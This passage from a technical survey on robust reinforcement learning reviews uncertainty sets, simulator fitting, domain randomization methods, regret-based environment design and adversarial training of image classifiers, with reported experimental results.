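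Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, keep the requirement that the set contain the true probabilities, but change its shape. In their example, an action leads to one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and estimated probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. How the probability divides between the first two states doesn't affect the return, but a small error in the third probability affects it a lot. The standard set treats all three alike and guarantees a return of −0.06 with 80 per cent confidence. A set that is wider for the first two states and narrower for the third guarantees 0.16 with the same confidence. The two sets have about the same volume, but the expected reward varies only half as much within the second.

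To find such a shape, they first solve the MDP with the average transition probabilities. They then use a weighted distance that allows less error for next states whose value is far from the middle of the range. Finally, they rescale the set until it again contains the true probabilities with the required confidence.

They tested the method on five small problems at 95 per cent confidence. For sets based on L1 distance, the table gives the gap between the return under the average model and the guaranteed return, as a fraction of the return under the average model. A gap of 1 means the guaranteed return is zero, and a larger gap means it is negative.

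| Problem | Bayesian, standard | Bayesian, reshaped | No prior, standard | No prior, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With a Bayesian prior, reshaping shrank the gap by a factor of 2.8 on average. For the cart with a pole, the closest of the five to a robot, the guaranteed return rose from 23 to 88 per cent of the return under the average model. Without a prior, the average factor was 1.6, and nearly all the improvement came from RiverSwim and machine replacement. The cart's guarantee hardly changed, so its large improvement required the prior as well as the reshaping.

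The choice of distance can matter even more than the weights. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, compared guarantees for RiverSwim from 100 samples per state and action. Without a prior and at 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed return was 655 with a weighted L1 set, which limits the sum of errors, and 7,156 with a weighted set that limits the largest single error.

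*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates a low quantile of the expected next value directly from posterior samples, without first building a confidence set. Its implicit sets are smaller than Bayesian confidence sets. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns sets whose shape suits the decision they support, in problems such as power grid planning.

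Sets shaped this way are tied to one task. Suppose the designer later changes the reward to penalise noise as well as falls. A set built with Behzadian and colleagues' method still contains the true probabilities with the stated confidence, but its shape may no longer suit the task. An RSVF set may not contain them and has to be rebuilt.

### Fitting a simulator to real movements

Counting transitions is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. It also wastes data, because one physical property may affect many states. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) converts the sets for separate transition probabilities into a set for the parameters they share. For example, the delivery robot pushes a crate with probability $1-f$ and climbs a ramp with probability $f$, where $f$ is the friction. If it has moved the crate in 50 of 100 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval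 for $f$ runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. The same interval applies to its probability of climbing the ramp, even if it has never tried.

A physics simulator links states in the same way, so engineers can estimate its parameters from a few real runs. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) does this with SimOpt, which starts with a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters and repeats four steps.

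1. Train a policy by domain randomization, with parameters drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy three times on the real robot.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator with thousands of different parameter values, and measure how far each simulated run departs from the real ones.
4. Shift the distribution towards the values with the smallest differences, with a limit on how much it may change per update.

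In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. The first policy missed. After two rounds, which used six real runs, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In another task, a different arm had to open a drawer. At first its fingers lost their grip on the handle, but after one round it succeeded in all 20 trials.

Chebotar and colleagues also showed why choosing wider ranges may not work. In a simulated version of the drawer task, training succeeded when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, the policy learned to reach the handle but not to open the drawer. Yet SimOpt started from a narrow distribution and adapted to a cabinet 22 centimetres away in five rounds. It moved the distribution, so the policy never had to handle all the positions in between at once.

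However, a fitted SimOpt distribution is not a confidence set. SimOpt minimises the average difference between simulated and real runs, and that average is lowest when all the probability is on the best-fitting parameters. The distribution can therefore become very narrow even when other parameters would explain the data almost as well. The limit on each update slows this narrowing but does not prevent it. An adversary restricted to such a distribution could be unable to choose the robot's true parameters.

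BayesSim (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) estimates the uncertainty that remains about the parameters. It draws parameters from a prior distribution, simulates a run with each draw, and summarises every run by a few statistics. A neural network or a similar model then learns which parameters are likely given the statistics. Given the statistics of real runs, the trained model returns a posterior distribution. This distribution can have several peaks, which is useful because different errors can have similar effects. For a pole on a cart, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one may explain the same movements. The posterior includes both, whereas a method that estimates only the best values would pick one.

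In the experiments, the "real" runs also came from simulators, with parameters that the researchers knew. On the cart with a pole, policies trained on the posterior did better than policies trained on the whole prior range. With an arm that moved a puck, the benefit depended on the task. When the arm could keep pushing and correct its mistakes, training on the full range of friction from 0.1 to 1.0 already worked very well. When it had to slide the puck to a distant target with one push, training on the full range worked poorly, because no single push suits every level of friction, and the narrower range from the posterior helped. These tests favour BayesSim because some setting of the simulator reproduced the "real" system exactly, which isn't true of a physical robot.

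Both methods train for average performance. For a worst-case guarantee, a designer could instead let an adversary pick any parameters from a region that holds 95 per cent of the posterior. The guarantee would then hold with 95 per cent probability if the prior and the simulator's equations were right. EPOpt, an earlier method that Chebotar and colleagues discuss, partly does this by training for bad cases and updating its models from data, but only in simulated environments.

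The designer's initial choices also limit what fitting can find. For the peg task, Chebotar and colleagues fitted 35 numbers describing the arm, the rope, the peg and the box with the hole. They gave the rope's density a starting standard deviation of only about 0.1 per cent of its mean, and the mean barely moved, from 2,500 to 2,500.12. In the drawer task, they allowed much more variation in the handle's friction, and its mean rose from 0.001 to 2.13. The fitted parameters for both tasks leave out control delay. If the real arm had a delay, SimOpt could imitate its effect only by adjusting other parameters, such as joint damping.

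### Regularizing over physical parameters

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2023) replaces the adversary with a penalty, like some of the methods with implied sets, but defines the set over the parameters of the transition function. The penalty reflects how far the value of the next state could fall if those parameters varied within the set. For example, if an extra kilogram lowers that value by 2 and the mass may be off by half a kilogram, the penalty is about 1 before discounting.

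If the designer doesn't know the set, one method generates it from the value function. The reported results were better in perturbed simulations and in transfer to the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The generated set depends on how strongly each parameter affects the estimated return. It doesn't measure how much the parameter varies in reality, so a designer who wants a realistic range still needs measurements.

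### Learning a generator of disturbances

Some disturbances don't fit into a short list of physical parameters. When the sun comes out, for instance, thousands of pixels in a camera image change together. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learned such changes from pairs of images, one original and one altered. Their generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a vector $z$ and produces an altered image, so the perturbation set is

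$$\{g(x,z):\lVert z\rVert\le\epsilon\}$$

The adversary chooses $z$ instead of changing pixels directly, so it can cast a shadow over a whole object but can't add arbitrary noise unless the generator has learned to produce it. Wong and Kolter learned sets for common image corruptions and for changes in lighting, and used them to train image classifiers that were more robust to both. The image pairs determine which alterations the generator learns, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the adversary can take them. A generator trained only on changes in lighting has no examples of fog to learn from.

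In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Xiaolin Sun and colleagues (2025) falsified a policy's camera images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They argued that the usual limits on pixel changes, even fairly large ones, hardly let an adversary alter what an image shows. Their method produces realistic images that show a different situation but are consistent with the preceding images. These images defeated defences that had withstood pixel-limited attacks. The experiments measured how much the false images harmed the policies, but not how often a real camera would make such errors.

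### Conditions missing from the data

A confidence level, like a budget based on detection errors, applies only to the conditions under which the designer collected the data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the radius of a set depends on whether the uncertainty comes from estimation error or from differences between the model and the conditions of use. More data reduces the estimation error but not those differences.

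More data can make the set less likely to cover new conditions. In the ten-state example, a million samples per state and action shrink the radius to about 0.005. Suppose the robot then moves to a floor where it falls once in a hundred steps instead of never. The new distribution is an L1 distance of 0.02 from the old one, so it is outside the set. The set based on 1,000 samples would have included it, but only because poorer estimates made that set much larger.

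One remedy is to estimate the centre of the set from data and choose its size separately. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, do this with sets of the form

$$\{(1-R)\,p+R\,q:\ q\text{ any distribution over next states}\}$$

where the data determine $p$. With probability $R$, the adversary can send the system to any state it likes. Their algorithm learns from a single stream of observations and provably converges to the robust solution, but the designer has to supply $R$.

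The designer can also collect data under several different conditions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* builds its set from mixtures of several given models, so the set is small if the models are similar and large if they differ. For a robot, the designer could fit one model each for carpet, tiles and gravel. Ice would still be outside the set unless some mixture of the three models behaved like it.

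Anyone estimating the set from data must also decide how to treat events that have not occurred. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* allows every distribution over next states when there are no samples for a transition. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell made one of the standard sets less cautious by treating every transition absent from the data as impossible. If the data came from a robot that had not fallen yet, this assumption would exclude falls.

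Even with plenty of relevant data, the designer has to choose a family of sets. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) lists sets based on likelihood, entropy and distance. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids for representing uncertainty about how good each action is, and describes a trade-off between ease of computation and the variety of errors a set can express. A designer with records from several floors can test the choice by building the set without one floor's data and checking whether it contains that floor.

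## Can training widen the set by itself?

A set estimated from data covers only the conditions present in that data. In a simulator, a program can go beyond them, for example by lowering the friction or doubling a mass as soon as the policy copes with the current conditions. Several methods therefore let a program choose the training conditions.

Such a program might extend a range, for example by lowering the minimum floor friction from 0.4 to 0.2. It might also add a kind of disturbance that the simulator did not vary before, such as a motor delay. Most of the methods can extend a range or choose well within it, but the designer still has to think of new kinds of disturbance.

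### Extending each range from its ends

OpenAI developed automatic domain randomization to train a robot hand, and described it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The method varies parameters such as friction, gravity and object size, and adjusts their ranges during training.

1. Every range starts as a single value, taken from a simulator calibrated to the real hand.
2. The program picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its range. It draws the other parameters from their current ranges, runs the policy and counts the successes.
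3. After enough runs at that end, the program compares the average number of successes with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the end moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below the lower threshold, the end moves back in.
4. Between these tests, the program runs ordinary training, with every parameter drawn from its range.

For example, suppose the friction ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. If the policy does well at 1.2, the upper end might move up to 1.25. If it does poorly at 0.8, the lower end might move up to 0.85.

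The researchers measured the overall width of the ranges by their average logarithm:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(h_i-l_i\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the ends of range $i$. Doubling every range raises this number by about 0.69.

They first tested the method on a simpler task than the cube. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 in a row, without dropping it. The table gives the average number of successes per trial, over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

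| Training | Width $\mathcal{H}$ | Simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, equal training time | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, much longer training | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training time, the two methods did about equally well in the simulator, but the policy with automatic ranges had almost five times as many successes on the real hand. The geometric mean width of its ranges was at least 1.6 times as large.

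The researchers took the manually chosen ranges from an earlier project and did not retune them after changing the robot hand and the simulator. A policy trained with those ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on the earlier hardware. The comparison therefore shows that the automatic method saved the work of retuning, but not that it would beat carefully tuned ranges after equal training.

The Rubik's cube test was a fixed sequence of 43 moves, as hard as solving a well-scrambled cube. After two weeks of training each, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves and one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8 and completed the sequence in two of ten trials. It had trained for months on more computers, so only the difference between 1.8 and 3.8 is a fair measure of what the automatic ranges contributed.

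Growing the ranges gradually also helped. New policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the widest ranges took longest. A fixed range that is too wide can also leave a policy at a poor solution, as the friction range for HalfCheetah apparently did.

The policy has a memory, so it can adjust to the hand and cube it is dealing with. In simulation, turning the whole cube over took about 5.6 seconds on the first attempt and about 4 seconds later in a trial. This ability to adjust may explain how the real hand coped with some disturbances that the simulator never included. It could still turn the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. They did not count successes under these conditions, so we know that the policy could sometimes cope, but not how reliably.

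Automatic domain randomization never adds a parameter to the list of parameters it randomizes. The designers wrote models of delayed commands and of play in the motors because the physics engine lacked them. They also chose the thresholds and the step size. For effects they had not modelled, they added disturbances from neural networks with random weights instead of a trained adversary.

The thresholds apply to averages, so a policy can pass the tests even if it always fails under certain combinations. Suppose it drops the cube only when the cube is both unusually large and unusually slippery. A test at the largest size draws the friction from its whole range, and most of those draws will be harmless. Therefore, unlike an exact solution of the minimax problem, the final ranges do not guarantee a minimum return.

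*Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni, 2025) also objects that the method needs too much data because it favours settings at the ends of the ranges. For the hand, the runs that tested the ends also served as training data, so those settings were over-represented. Tiboni helped develop a competing method, DORAEMON, which chooses the whole distribution of settings at once.

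### Choosing a distribution of settings

DORAEMON comes from *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023). It makes the distribution $p$ of simulator settings $\xi$ as spread out as possible while the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathcal{H}(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\xi\sim p}(\text{success})\ge c$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when all settings are equally likely. A limit on the change per update keeps training stable. The distribution stops widening when further spread would push the success rate below $c$. With $c=0.5$, the policy may fail in up to half of the settings it trains on. The designer chooses $c$, defines success and lists the parameters.

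Bhairav Mehta and colleagues' *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) introduced a different method with a similar name. Several small learners, called particles, each propose settings within given ranges. The program runs the same policy in each proposed environment and in an unmodified reference environment. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of run apart. The discriminator's output determines the particles' rewards, so they move towards settings that change the robot's behaviour. A separate term pushes the particles apart to keep the proposals varied.

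This method shifts training towards informative settings but does not extend the ranges. Behaviour can also change without the policy failing. A heavier robot, for example, may walk more slowly and still arrive. A small loss of grip may hardly change a typical run, even if it causes one fall in a hundred.

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* that adversarial methods of this kind usually assume every proposed environment is solvable. Their method, GoFlow, also addresses a limitation of DORAEMON and OpenAI's method, which both treat the parameters as independent. Suppose a policy can balance a heavy pole only on a heavy cart. With independent ranges, training that includes heavy poles and light carts must also include heavy poles on light carts, which the policy can't balance.

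GoFlow represents the distribution by a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. It can learn that heavy poles should come with heavy carts, or that two separate regions are feasible and the space between them is not. The policy and the distribution train together on

$$\max_{p,\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(p)-\beta\,D(p_{\text{old}},p)\right\}$$

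where $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's return with settings $\xi$. The first term favours settings where the policy does well, the second favours variety, and the third penalises sudden changes of the distribution. To keep the distribution from collapsing onto a small region, GoFlow tests the policy on settings drawn evenly from the whole permitted range.

Curtis and colleagues measured coverage, the percentage of that range in which the policy passed a performance threshold. These are averages over five training runs:

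| Task | Uniform sampling | OpenAI's method | DORAEMON | GoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Ant | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Quadcopter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 27.5 |
| Humanoid | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Gear insertion | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

GoFlow had the highest coverage on every task, although on some of them its lead over the next best method could have been due to chance. The percentages are low because the researchers deliberately chose enormous ranges. The pole's mass, for example, ran from 0.01 to 20. Much of such a range may be impossible for any policy to handle, so a coverage of 5.6 per cent could be close to the maximum or far below it.

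These ranges may also have put OpenAI's method at a disadvantage. The method is meant to start from a setting that works and expand from there, but the middle of these ranges was sometimes infeasible.

Curtis and colleagues also averaged the worst tenth of the returns, and by this measure uniform sampling did better than GoFlow on Ant, the four-legged robot and the humanoid. For the humanoid, the averages were 657 with uniform sampling and 377 with GoFlow. GoFlow may spend too little time on the hardest settings, because its objective favours those with high returns. A designer who cares most about rare disasters could reasonably prefer uniform sampling on these three tasks.

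Curtis and colleagues tested policies that push a gear onto a shaft by touch on a real robot arm. They shifted the arm by up to a centimetre as it picked up the gear, so the policy did not know exactly how the gear sat in the gripper. GoFlow succeeded in nine of ten trials, compared with six for uniform sampling, five for each of three other learned methods and three for training without randomization. With ten trials each, a gap as large as nine to six would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time, and only GoFlow's advantage over training without randomization is clear.

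Curtis and colleagues also use the learned distribution after training, to help predict whether a policy will succeed. If a gear's position is too uncertain, the robot moves its camera closer before trying to insert the gear. This method only addresses uncertainty about the parameters the designer listed, which for this task are two coordinates and one angle, so it would not detect a burr on the gear's edge.

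### Rewarding the adversary for regret

In unsupervised environment design, the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and a program chooses their values to suit the protagonist's current policy. An adversary that controls the whole environment can make a task impossible, and the protagonist then learns nothing. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) avoid this by changing the adversary's reward.

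Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a third network as well, called the antagonist. It attempts the same task as the protagonist in the same environments. The adversary's reward is the difference between the two returns:

$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

If the antagonist does as well as anyone could, this equals the protagonist's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, and the adversary can choose between three floor plans:

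| Floor plan | Protagonist's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Maze with a way through | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case adversary chooses the walled-in goal, because the protagonist's return is lowest there. Every policy scores 0 on that plan, so the protagonist learns nothing from it. An adversary rewarded for regret chooses the maze instead. Once the protagonist can solve the maze, the regret there falls and the adversary has to find a harder one. If quick solutions earn more, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist's return is highest there.

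Regret also leads to a better choice of policy. Suppose every success is worth 8 to 10 and every failure 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 2, while a policy that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 6. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the second policy. Dennis and colleagues prove this for any task where the gap between success and failure is larger than the spread within each, provided that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Neither the worst-case objective nor averaging guarantees this. One unsolvable environment can give all policies the same minimum reward, and in one of the paper's examples, the policy that always succeeds averages 75, but policies that sometimes fail average 80.

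In the main PAIRED experiment, the adversary placed the start, the goal and a number of blocks on a grid. The protagonists were then tested on layouts drawn by people. On a labyrinth, the PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies trained against a worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, the PAIRED policies succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others in none. The adversary had learned to arrange the blocks in ways that resembled parts of a maze, without being given a description of one.

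The second experiment is closer to RARL. An adversary added torques to the joints of a simulated hopper, and over 300 rounds its strength rose from 10 to 100 per cent of the hopper's own. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary could apply the same torques but gained nothing by making hopping impossible, since the antagonist would then fail too. The PAIRED policy also did better when mass and friction changed. Regret can thus partly replace a carefully chosen budget, but Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with an adversary that was too strong, not with one that had a tuned budget.

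The theory requires a very good antagonist. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium where the antagonist and the adversary together make the measured regret as large as they can. Without this coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. If neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a maze, the measured regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for proposing it, even if a solution exists.

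Regret can also stay high when training cannot reduce it. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and a robot may open only one. The protagonist has to guess, so it averages 5 out of 10. PAIRED compares that average with the antagonist's best run, which scores 10 if the antagonist guesses right even once. The regret then stays at 5 however long training lasts, so the adversary may keep proposing the two doors instead of a maze with a regret of 3 that the protagonist could learn to solve.

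PAIRED can produce arrangements that the designer never imagined, but only from the parts the designer supplied. An adversary that can only place blocks cannot make the floor slippery. Replacing the adversary with a language model does not in itself change this. The language model in *Robust Gymnasium*, for instance, chose false observations within limits that the researchers had set.

### Random networks in place of physical parameters

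Cha and colleagues, who disturbed their humanoid's joint torques instead of its masses and friction, wanted a broader family of disturbances than the parameters provide. Their argument starts from the equation of motion. When a designer changes parameters $p$ such as masses or friction, the terms for inertia, gravity, contact and the motors all change. Moving every change to one side leaves the nominal robot with an extra torque:

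$$\bar N(s,\ddot q)=\tau_{\text{motor}}+\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p)$$

Here $\bar N$ adds up the nominal robot's terms for inertia, motion, gravity and contact, $\ddot q$ is the acceleration of the joints and the base, and $s$ is the full state. Each setting of the parameters gives one function $\tau_{\text{DR}}(\cdot\,;p)$, so randomizing the parameters amounts to drawing from the family

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{DR}}=\{\tau_{\text{DR}}(\cdot\,;p):p\in\mathcal{P}_{\text{sim}}\}$$

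where $\mathcal{P}_{\text{sim}}$ contains all the settings that the simulator allows. Cha and colleagues conclude that successful transfer requires the torque equivalent to the reality gap to lie in this family. As a condition for a guarantee, this is right. As a condition for success it is too strict, since many policies cope with disturbances outside their training set.

Wider ranges enlarge the family, but every member still follows the simulator's equations. If a simulator models joint friction as proportional to speed, no coefficient will reproduce a gear that sticks at certain angles. Cha and colleagues' robot, TOCABI, weighs about 100 kilograms and has a gear ratio of 100 to 1, which makes its joints hard to model accurately.

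The researchers therefore generated the extra torque with a small, untrained neural network that takes the robot's state as input. The program draws new random weights for the network at the start of each practice run, so the robot faces a different pattern of torques that depends on how it moves. The output is limited to 50 newton-metres per joint. It is zero when the input is zero, because the researchers assumed that the model is most accurate for a robot at rest in its default posture. Half of the simulated robots train without any disturbance, which the researchers found necessary for learning a proper gait.

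They compared these policies with two alternatives, one using ordinary parameter randomization and the other using random forces that do not depend on the state. The table shows the results of four simulated tests. The first two rows give the percentage of successful 20-second walks, and the last two describe three policies per method.

| Test | Parameters | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
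| Standard parameter ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Wider parameter ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Springs in the joints, target 0.8 m/s | two fell, one stood still | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet, 60 seconds | all fell within 6 seconds | two fell | none fell |

The first row is the most striking because the parameter-randomized policies had trained on exactly those ranges, while the policies trained with random networks had trained with fixed masses and friction. The second row is harder to interpret because the paper describes its friction range inconsistently.

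The springs were a new kind of disturbance for all three methods. Their stiffness was 250 newton-metres per radian, so a joint that bent 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its starting angle met a torque of 50 newton-metres, the largest the networks could produce in training. The policies trained with random networks kept walking, but at less than half the target speed.

Some of the advantage may have other causes. In the test with the springs, the parameter-randomized policies were already slower before the springs were present, averaging 0.42 metres per second compared with 0.83 for the policies trained with networks. During training, the program also gave the true values of the injected torques to the network that estimates returns, and taught the policy's memory to reconstruct them. The paper lists no such information about the randomized masses and friction.

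Parameter randomization depended on well-chosen ranges, too. Cha and colleagues trained policies with three sets of ranges and measured how far the forward speed strayed from the command. These were the errors, with the range of link masses as an example of the width:

| Ranges | Link masses, relative to standard | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.201 m/s |
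| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.265 m/s |

The researchers attribute the poorer performance with wide ranges to overcautious behaviour. The narrow ranges probably did worst because the policies trained in one simulator and walked in another, which created a small reality gap. Sideways speed and turning hardly depended on the ranges. In a separate test under nominal conditions, the policies trained with random networks had a forward speed error of 0.134 metres per second, lower than with any of the three sets of ranges.

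All three methods worked about equally well when the real TOCABI walked on the laboratory's uneven and slippery floor. Cha and colleagues then fitted the robot with different feet that added 3 kilograms each, attached extra batteries to its base, and had it walk over a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. All the policies trained with parameter randomization fell, while some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with random networks crossed the mat. The experiment was small, with only three training runs per method, but it tested real disturbances that nobody had simulated, and the methods ranked in the same order as on the simulated soft ground.

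A designer still has to choose the random networks' channel, maximum torque and force, inputs and spread of weights. The networks also leave out some disturbances that the ordinary method includes. The parameter-randomized policies were trained with sudden pushes that changed the base's speed by up to half a metre per second. The networks could apply at most 80 newtons to the base, and that force would take about 0.6 seconds to change the speed of a free 100-kilogram body by that much.

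## Does the problem also arise for classifiers, game players and language models?

People also train image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models against adversaries, and someone has to decide which attacks the adversaries may use. In all three cases, this training usually protects a system much better against the attacks it was trained on than against new ones.

### Image classifiers

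An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often only slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is a disturbance to the observation, but it has no later consequences because the classifier makes only one decision. The standard defence trains the classifier on the most damaging permitted alteration of each training image. Usually, an alteration is permitted if some measure of its size is within a limit. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel, so the adversary can alter every pixel a little. An $L_1$ limit caps the total change across all pixels, so the adversary can alter a few pixels a lot.

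In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that robustness to one of these attacks can rule out robustness to the other. In their example, a classifier must distinguish class $+1$ from class $-1$ using one strong feature, which usually equals the class label, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the class.

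Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class. Their sum is about 300 or −300, give or take 100, so its sign almost always reveals the class. An adversary that may change every feature by 0.06 can move the sum from 300 to −300, but it barely affects the strong feature. An adversary that may change the features by 2 in total can flip the strong feature, but it can only lower the sum from 300 to 298. A classifier would therefore have to rely on the strong feature to withstand the first adversary and on the weak ones to withstand the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an error rate below 50 per cent when averaged over the two adversaries, which is the rate it would get by always giving the same answer.

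The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on $L_\infty$ changes labelled 71 per cent of the test images correctly under such changes, but only 16 per cent when the adversary could use either $L_\infty$ or $L_1$ changes on each image. A classifier trained on $L_1$ changes did much better against this adversary, labelling 53 per cent correctly. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image raised this to 61 per cent. A single classifier that matched each of the first two on its own attack could have reached as much as 66 per cent.

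A set that includes two attacks may still leave out their combination, as with the heavy cart in a headwind. A classifier trained on both $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts correctly classified 66 per cent of the images when the adversary had to choose one attack, but 56 per cent when the adversary could combine weaker versions of both.

Tramèr and Boneh also found a case where training included the right kinds of attack but searched for them badly. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ changes. (An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes.) The classifier appeared to resist all three, but attacks that did not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52 per cent. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so a tiny change to one had no effect, and the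 gradient gave gradient-based attacks no direction to follow. A large change could cross the threshold and cause an error.

### Distortions that classifiers had not trained on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers on six attacks that most of them had not been trained against, such as simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 means that a classifier does as well as one trained against that attack. Raising the $L_\infty$ budget in training from 4 to 32 made the classifier more robust to $L_\infty$ attacks, with the score rising from 72 to 88, but less robust to the six other attacks, with the average score falling from 42 to 32. Training against $L_2$ attacks gave a better average of 50.7, and adding $L_\infty$ attacks raised it only to 50.9 while doubling the computation.

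In a later version of the paper with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) used eight held-out attacks, including warping, snow and overlaid coloured polygons. These are the percentages of images that some of their classifiers labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | $L_\infty$ attack | Average of eight held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
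| ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_2$ | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base | $L_\infty$ | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 against the held-out attacks, but much less than against the attack used in training. DINOv2 had the highest average without any adversarial training, so better general training can also make a classifier more robust to unforeseen attacks. But each model's accuracy varied widely between attacks. ViT-base classified 53 per cent of the images correctly under an attack on their JPEG compression and 8 per cent under the polygon attack, while DINOv2 classified 14 and 46 per cent correctly.

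Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025 and 2026. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) and *TaFD* (2026) address robustness to several kinds of attack, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) addresses attacks of different strengths. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an arms race between attacks and defences that all limit changes to a small size. It proposes instead to define the set of allowed changes using models of how the data vary, an idea close to Wong and Kolter's image generator.

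### Go programs

In the board game Go, the rules define the whole perturbation set, because an opponent can only make legal moves. A program that solved the game would never do worse than its guaranteed result against any opponent. But there are far too many possible games to practise them all, and the rules do not determine which opponents a program meets in training.

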